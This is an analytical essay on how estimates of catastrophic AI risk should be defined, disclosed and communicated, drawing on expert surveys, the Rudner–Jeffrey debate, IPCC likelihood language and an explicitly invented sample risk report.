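Forecasters usually give a percentage, but the harm it refers to can be just as unclear. The research group AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. For the 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers. They asked different groups different versions of a question about catastrophe, and also asked about the long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

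| Outcome | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |

The median answer to the third question was twice the median answer to the first. But the third outcome can't be more probable than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that the third question made people think of a specific, vivid way for things to go wrong.

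Including disempowerment may also have raised the answers. The mean was 16.2% when the question included it and 9% when extinction was the only example, but both medians were 5%. People answering the second question also had to assume that the advanced AI would exist at some point, and to divide 100% between five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The difference between the means therefore doesn't show how much probability people gave to disempowerment without extinction.

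The word "similarly" causes a deeper problem, because everyone has to make a value judgement before giving a probability. Suppose two researchers both expect a 2% chance of extinction and an 8% chance that people live on comfortably but never govern themselves again. One thinks permanent loss of self-government is about as severe as extinction, so she answers 10%. The other thinks nothing is as severe as extinction, so he answers 2%. They agree on how likely each outcome is, but anyone who compares their answers will think they disagree by a factor of five.

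The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this in a 2022 tournament by defining outcomes by numbers of people. It counted humanity as extinct if the population fell below 5,000, and defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, how likely AI was to cause each outcome by 2100.

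| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

If we treat each column as one person's forecast and use today's population of eight billion, we can multiply each probability by the number of deaths. The experts then expect at least 0.03 × 8 billion + 0.09 × 0.8 billion = 312 million deaths, and the superforecasters at least 44 million. These estimates differ by a factor of about seven, and none of the difference comes from different views about how bad disempowerment is. But a permanent dictatorship under which everyone survived would count as neither outcome, so someone who gives low probabilities may still be worried about AI.

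A later project by the institute shows how much the choice of outcome can affect an apparent disagreement. It brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. When the question covered a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including severe declines in population and wellbeing, the answers were about 40% and 30%. Both the period and the definition changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the figures for 2100 alone would not have shown that the sceptics saw a substantial chance of severe harm from AI over the longer period.

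The format in which people are asked to state a probability can affect their answer even more than the outcome they are asked about. In another study, the institute asked American college graduates about the risk of extinction. Those who answered in percentages typically gave a few per cent, while those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events, typically gave less than 1 in 10 million. The definition of extinction can't explain a gap that large. Most of these people probably had no settled probability in mind, and the format of the question largely determined the number they gave.

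## What an estimate of AI risk should disclose

A developer who calls a risk "low" may mean that the harm is unlikely or that it is tolerable, and readers can't tell which. One remedy is for experts to report only how likely each harm is and let readers decide how bad it would be. In the 1950s, the philosophers Richard Rudner and Richard Jeffrey disagreed about whether experts can do this.

### Whether experts can leave values to the reader

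*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) starts from the fact that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur before they tested the first atomic bomb, and whether they ever asked themselves that question.

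Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Suppose tests make it 99% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. If clean vaccine does 1 unit of good in either case, and contaminated vaccine does 1,000 units of harm to the child's family but 20 to the monkey's owner, the expected values are

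child: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

monkey: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79

If a batch of vaccine is 99% likely to be safe, the doctor should refuse it and the vet should use it. A scientist helps both by reporting that probability, since declaring the batch safe or unsafe would give one of them bad advice.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and must again decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted that this and other difficulties might be fatal to his view. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's later defenders have failed to refute Jeffrey. He thinks they have also failed to refute Levi, who held that value judgements enter decisions about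 how to act but not about what to believe.

Jeffrey's advice suits AI risk because readers of an estimate disagree about how bad the harms are. *Inductive Risk* quotes Heather Douglas's view that scientists should consider the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". An expert could take this too far by reporting 2% when her evidence supports 1%, because she thinks missing a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm. A regulator who then adds a safety margin has allowed for the same danger twice.

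An expert can't leave every value judgement to the reader, because she has to choose which harms to estimate, how to define them and when to stop collecting evidence. Rudner thought scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make. The expert should therefore publish these choices, while keeping her view of a harm's severity out of its probability.

### What exactly might happen

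A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of days like this one, or that it will rain for 40% of the day. Gasiola and colleagues use this example to show that a probability is ambiguous until someone defines the event. For an AI system, the event could be harm in a given interaction or harm in at least one interaction during a year. Suppose the chance of harm is one in 100 million per interaction, and people have a billion independent interactions with the system each year. The expected number of harms is ten, and the chance of at least one is

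1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

Depending on the interpretation it chooses, a developer could truthfully publish a risk estimate of either "one in 100 million" or "nearly certain". Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation suits them, and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

The calculation also assumes that the harms are independent. Suppose instead that the system has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that causes harm in one in a million interactions, and that it causes no harm without the flaw. The chance of harm in a given interaction is still one in 100 million, and the expected number of harms is still ten. But the chance of any harm during the year is now only about 1%, and if the flaw exists, about 1,000 people will be harmed. An estimate should therefore state the number of interactions,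 the period, the expected number of harms, the chance of at least one, and whether the harms would have a common cause.

A developer that has seen no harm should publish the amount of testing and an upper limit on the rate of harm, rather than a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues point out that reporting zero rewards companies for collecting little data. Publishing these two figures removes that reward. If a developer has recorded ten million interactions without harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10 million, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a billion interactions would produce about 300 harms.

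Some definitions of catastrophe can't be checked. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* discusses the "permanent loss of humanity's potential", which no finite period of observation can confirm, because people might recover later. An estimator can replace it with something observable, such as a country holding no free national election for 20 years. This definition will misclassify a country that recovers in the twenty-first year, but readers can see the error and allow for it.

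### A separate line for each harm

An estimate should separately report the number of deaths, the amount of money lost, and how many people lose self-government and for how long. A reader who disagrees with the estimator about how these harms compare can then apply her own weights, which she can't do if the estimator publishes only a total.

Some harms have no obvious unit. Gasiola and colleagues note that when someone's personal data leaks, the harm may be lost control over their life or fear of future misuse, neither of which leaves visible evidence. The estimator can still describe the outcome, for example as "the medical records of two million people become public". This description doesn't measure how bad the leak is, but neither does a death count measure how bad the deaths are.

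Each line should also cover everyone affected. A single social media post may affect a reader's mental health only slightly, so an assessor who considers posts one at a time could dismiss a harm that becomes serious when added up over a year and a large population.

### Why words need numbers beside them

Climate scientists have long reported uncertain findings to governments. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines seven terms for likelihood, from "virtually certain" (at least 99%) to "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%). Such definitions help only if readers know and use them.

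Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers interpret the IPCC's probability terms as the IPCC defines them. They showed 223 people from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave the probability they thought the scientists intended and the lowest and highest values it could have. One group saw only the sentences, while another could click a button to see the official definitions at any time. The table shows how many people in these two groups gave a range wholly within the official one.

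| Term | Official meaning | Without definitions | With definitions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

About half of each group gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above 10%. People's best estimates were generally closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Some sentences contained confusing double negatives, but answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term.

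Two further groups saw a numerical range next to each term, either the official range or a narrower one. Budescu and colleagues expected this to work better than a separate table, because readers can't overlook it, and they report that it was effective. Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Readers again interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended, and adding numerical ranges again brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

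A developer who calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" and means one in 10,000 should expect many readers to imagine something above 10%. The IPCC's terms would not help much even if everyone understood them, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both one in 200 and one in a billion. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers interpret these words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, so readers of an AI risk report would mix severity back into the probability.

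Estimators should usually give each number as a range and explain where its ends come from. "0.1% to 5%" could be one person's uncertainty, the spread of opinion among ten experts, or the results of two models. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate how wrong their whole picture of a problem may be, and that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest asking each member to write down an estimate before any discussion.

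*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually express uncertainty through narrative or several scenarios instead of explicit probabilities, which makes them hard to use for setting limits or comparing policies. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends aiming for the higher levels of Paté-Cornell's scale for treating uncertainty. At Level 1, analysts identify only the worst case, and at Level 5 they present a family of risk curves like Kaplan and Garrick's. The higher levels are a good aim for fraud, where data are plentiful. For extinction, a detailed family of curves would probably suggest more knowledge than anyone has, and it would be more honest to give a wide range and describe the evidence plainly.

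### How good the evidence is

Keynes's distinction between a probability and the weight of evidence behind it has a practical counterpart in the IPCC's reports. Besides likelihood, IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that readers should not interpret confidence as a probability. They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not", which means a probability of 33% to 66%, when they don't know.

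Under their rules, authors should state a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should say only that. An author who applied this strictly to extinction from AI would give no probability. The rule makes sense for scientists who can leave a question open, but a government deciding whether to permit a new model has to act on some view of the risk. A rough range labelled "limited evidence, low agreement" is more useful to the government than no range.

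Assessors need not be embarrassed to admit that their evidence is weak. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that a statement about the strength of knowledge helps decision-makers judge, for example, whether to collect more data before they act, and is not a grade for the assessment. Assessors should also name the method behind each probability. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, found that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods by both frequentist and Bayesian methods, so the same likelihood term can rest on quite different reasoning.

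Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes putting numbers on the evidence as well. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a guess based on the visible faces would be 1/3. Lohn would ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't, and count the rest as ignorance. An expert with 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.25. So does an expert with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance, because Lohn calculates the probability from the first two numbers alone.

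The example shows how much a single probability can leave out, but also that the new numbers depend on conventions. If we split the second expert's ignorance equally between the two outcomes, her probability is about 0.5, not 0.25. The same problem arises when we combine experts' answers. Suppose two experts put the evidence for a catastrophe at 0.15 and 0.2. Lohn's combined figure is 0.32 if everything else is ignorance, but 0.03 or 0.042, depending on the combination rule, if everything else is evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges this weakness, and he would ask his two questions in addition to the one about probability, not in place of it. The questions are worth asking, but an analyst should publish the experts' separate answers before any combined score.

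### A sample report

An estimator who adds different harms together should publish the exchange rates, say who chose them, list what the total leaves out, and give the break-even rate for any decision the total is meant to inform. All the estimates in the following example are invented. The single figure is "expected harm in the first year after release: equivalent to 210 deaths", and the tables show the report it replaces.

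| Harm in the first year | Severity if it happens | Probability (best estimate) | Evidence; agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack that the model made possible | 10,000 deaths | 0.01–1% (0.1%) | Limited; low |
| Large-scale fraud | $5 billion lost | 20–40% (30%) | Robust; high |
| Rulers use the model to end free elections | 50 million people, at least 20 years | 0.01–0.5% (0.05%) | Limited; low |

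| Other entries | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | A billion interactions with current safeguards, compared with no release |
| Ranges | Lowest and highest answers from ten assessors, written down before discussion |
| Exchange rates | $10 million a death, as used by American agencies; 100,000 deaths for the loss of free elections, chosen by the company's risk committee |
| Break-even rate | Halving the election risk is better than halving the attack risk if the loss of free elections is worse than 20,000 deaths (from 200 to 1 million across the ranges) |
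| Left out | Extinction, injuries, harm after the first year, benefits |

The expected harm from attacks is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 deaths. Fraud has an expected cost of $1.5 billion, which counts as 150 deaths, and the loss of free elections counts as 0.0005 × 100,000 = 50 deaths. The total is the equivalent of 210 deaths, but it is 111 at the low end of the probability ranges and 800 at the high end.

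Only the full report shows that fraud makes up more than two-thirds of the total. Someone who thinks the loss of free elections is as bad as a million deaths can use it to recalculate the total as 660. If she had only the single figure, she wouldn't know it included that harm.

The full report also helps the company choose between safeguards. At the committee's exchange rate of 100,000 deaths, halving the election risk avoids the equivalent of 25 deaths, while halving the attack risk avoids five. But the break-even rate, at which the two safeguards would be equally good, could be as high as a million deaths, so the election safeguard could be the worse choice even if everyone accepts the committee's rate. Given the limited evidence, the company might do better to study both risks further before it chooses.

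The most important disclosure may be that the estimate leaves out extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people would add 8,000 expected deaths, almost forty times the estimate's total of 210. The assessors may have had good reasons for leaving it out, but readers should not take 210 as the expected harm from the model.

### Whether decision-makers need one number

A minister with only an hour may not want to read two tables, and a regulator comparing hundreds of systems needs some way to sort them. Wisakanto and colleagues have a reasonable case for combining their estimates in a report card. The report card can still show the separate lines, which readers can't recover from the total. With those lines and the exchange rates, readers can calculate the total themselves.

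A single number may not settle what to do. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, which many experts found bewildering. If a regulator wants to rank developers by one score, it should set the exchange rates between harms itself. Otherwise a company could improve its ranking by giving a lower rate to the harms its models are most likely to cause.

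### Whether separate lines avoid hard choices

An independent estimator is usually right to list deaths and lost elections separately, even though this leaves the hardest question to someone else. She has no special authority to decide how many deaths are as bad as the loss of free elections. Jeffrey's scientist likewise leaves the doctor and the vet to make their own decisions.

A company that releases its own model makes the decision as well as the estimate, so it can't claim that the harms were impossible to compare and then release the model without giving a reason. It should either state the exchange rate between harms that it used or show that release was the better choice at every rate it considers reasonable. If it used another rule, such as a separate limit for each harm, it should publish that rule, including any limits.

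### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the more basic objection that forecasters of extinction from AI have to rely on judgement, because they have no comparable past cases and no tested theory. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, although no one has recorded such an impact, by combining physics with observations of thousands of small ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero.

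A good record on other questions doesn't show whose judgement to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows them but never reports a probability below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But she is wrong only about rare events, and only slightly in absolute terms, so one common scoring method would need around 100 million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better. Another method would need around a trillion.

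Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, and it can't do so with a number that nobody can explain. These are strong reasons not to treat a median of 3% as a measurement, but they don't justify keeping estimates secret. Narayanan and Kapoor want each forecast to come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind it, as in the sample report. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing.

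The essay's advice on policy is less convincing. It recommends policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and that help even if the risk is negligible, and it rejects restrictions on AI development as likely to increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high. The reader is right, since a policy chosen only for the low end of a range isn't robust across the range.

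Later writers mostly accept that the estimates are weak but disagree about what to do. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. But that trend would describe current technology, and people are worried about future systems. Lohn responds by asking about the evidence on each side, though he thinks policymakers should be as sceptical of the answers as of the probabilities.

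Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it. If we were sure to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but we would still need to prepare to deflect one. AI has no clear "no prevention" case to measure against, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. An estimator can still give one probability for each policy under consideration, such as releasing a model now or after six more months of testing, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

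When nobody can defend even a rough range, an analyst can still publish a break-even probability. Suppose a policy costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, the cost is equivalent to 1,000 deaths. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the policy is worthwhile when

½ × p × 8,000,000,000 > 1,000

which is true if the risk p is above one in 4 million. A reader then has to judge only whether the risk is higher than that.

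Narayanan and Kapoor would object that with billions of lives at stake, this method can justify drastic policies on almost no evidence. The calculation is most misleading when the policy's assumed benefit is a guess. If the policy might double the risk instead of halving it, no value of p can justify the policy without some view of which effect is more likely. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors who don't know the direction of an effect to describe the conditions and evidence for each possibility. An analyst who publishes a break-even probability should do the same for the policy's effect on the risk.
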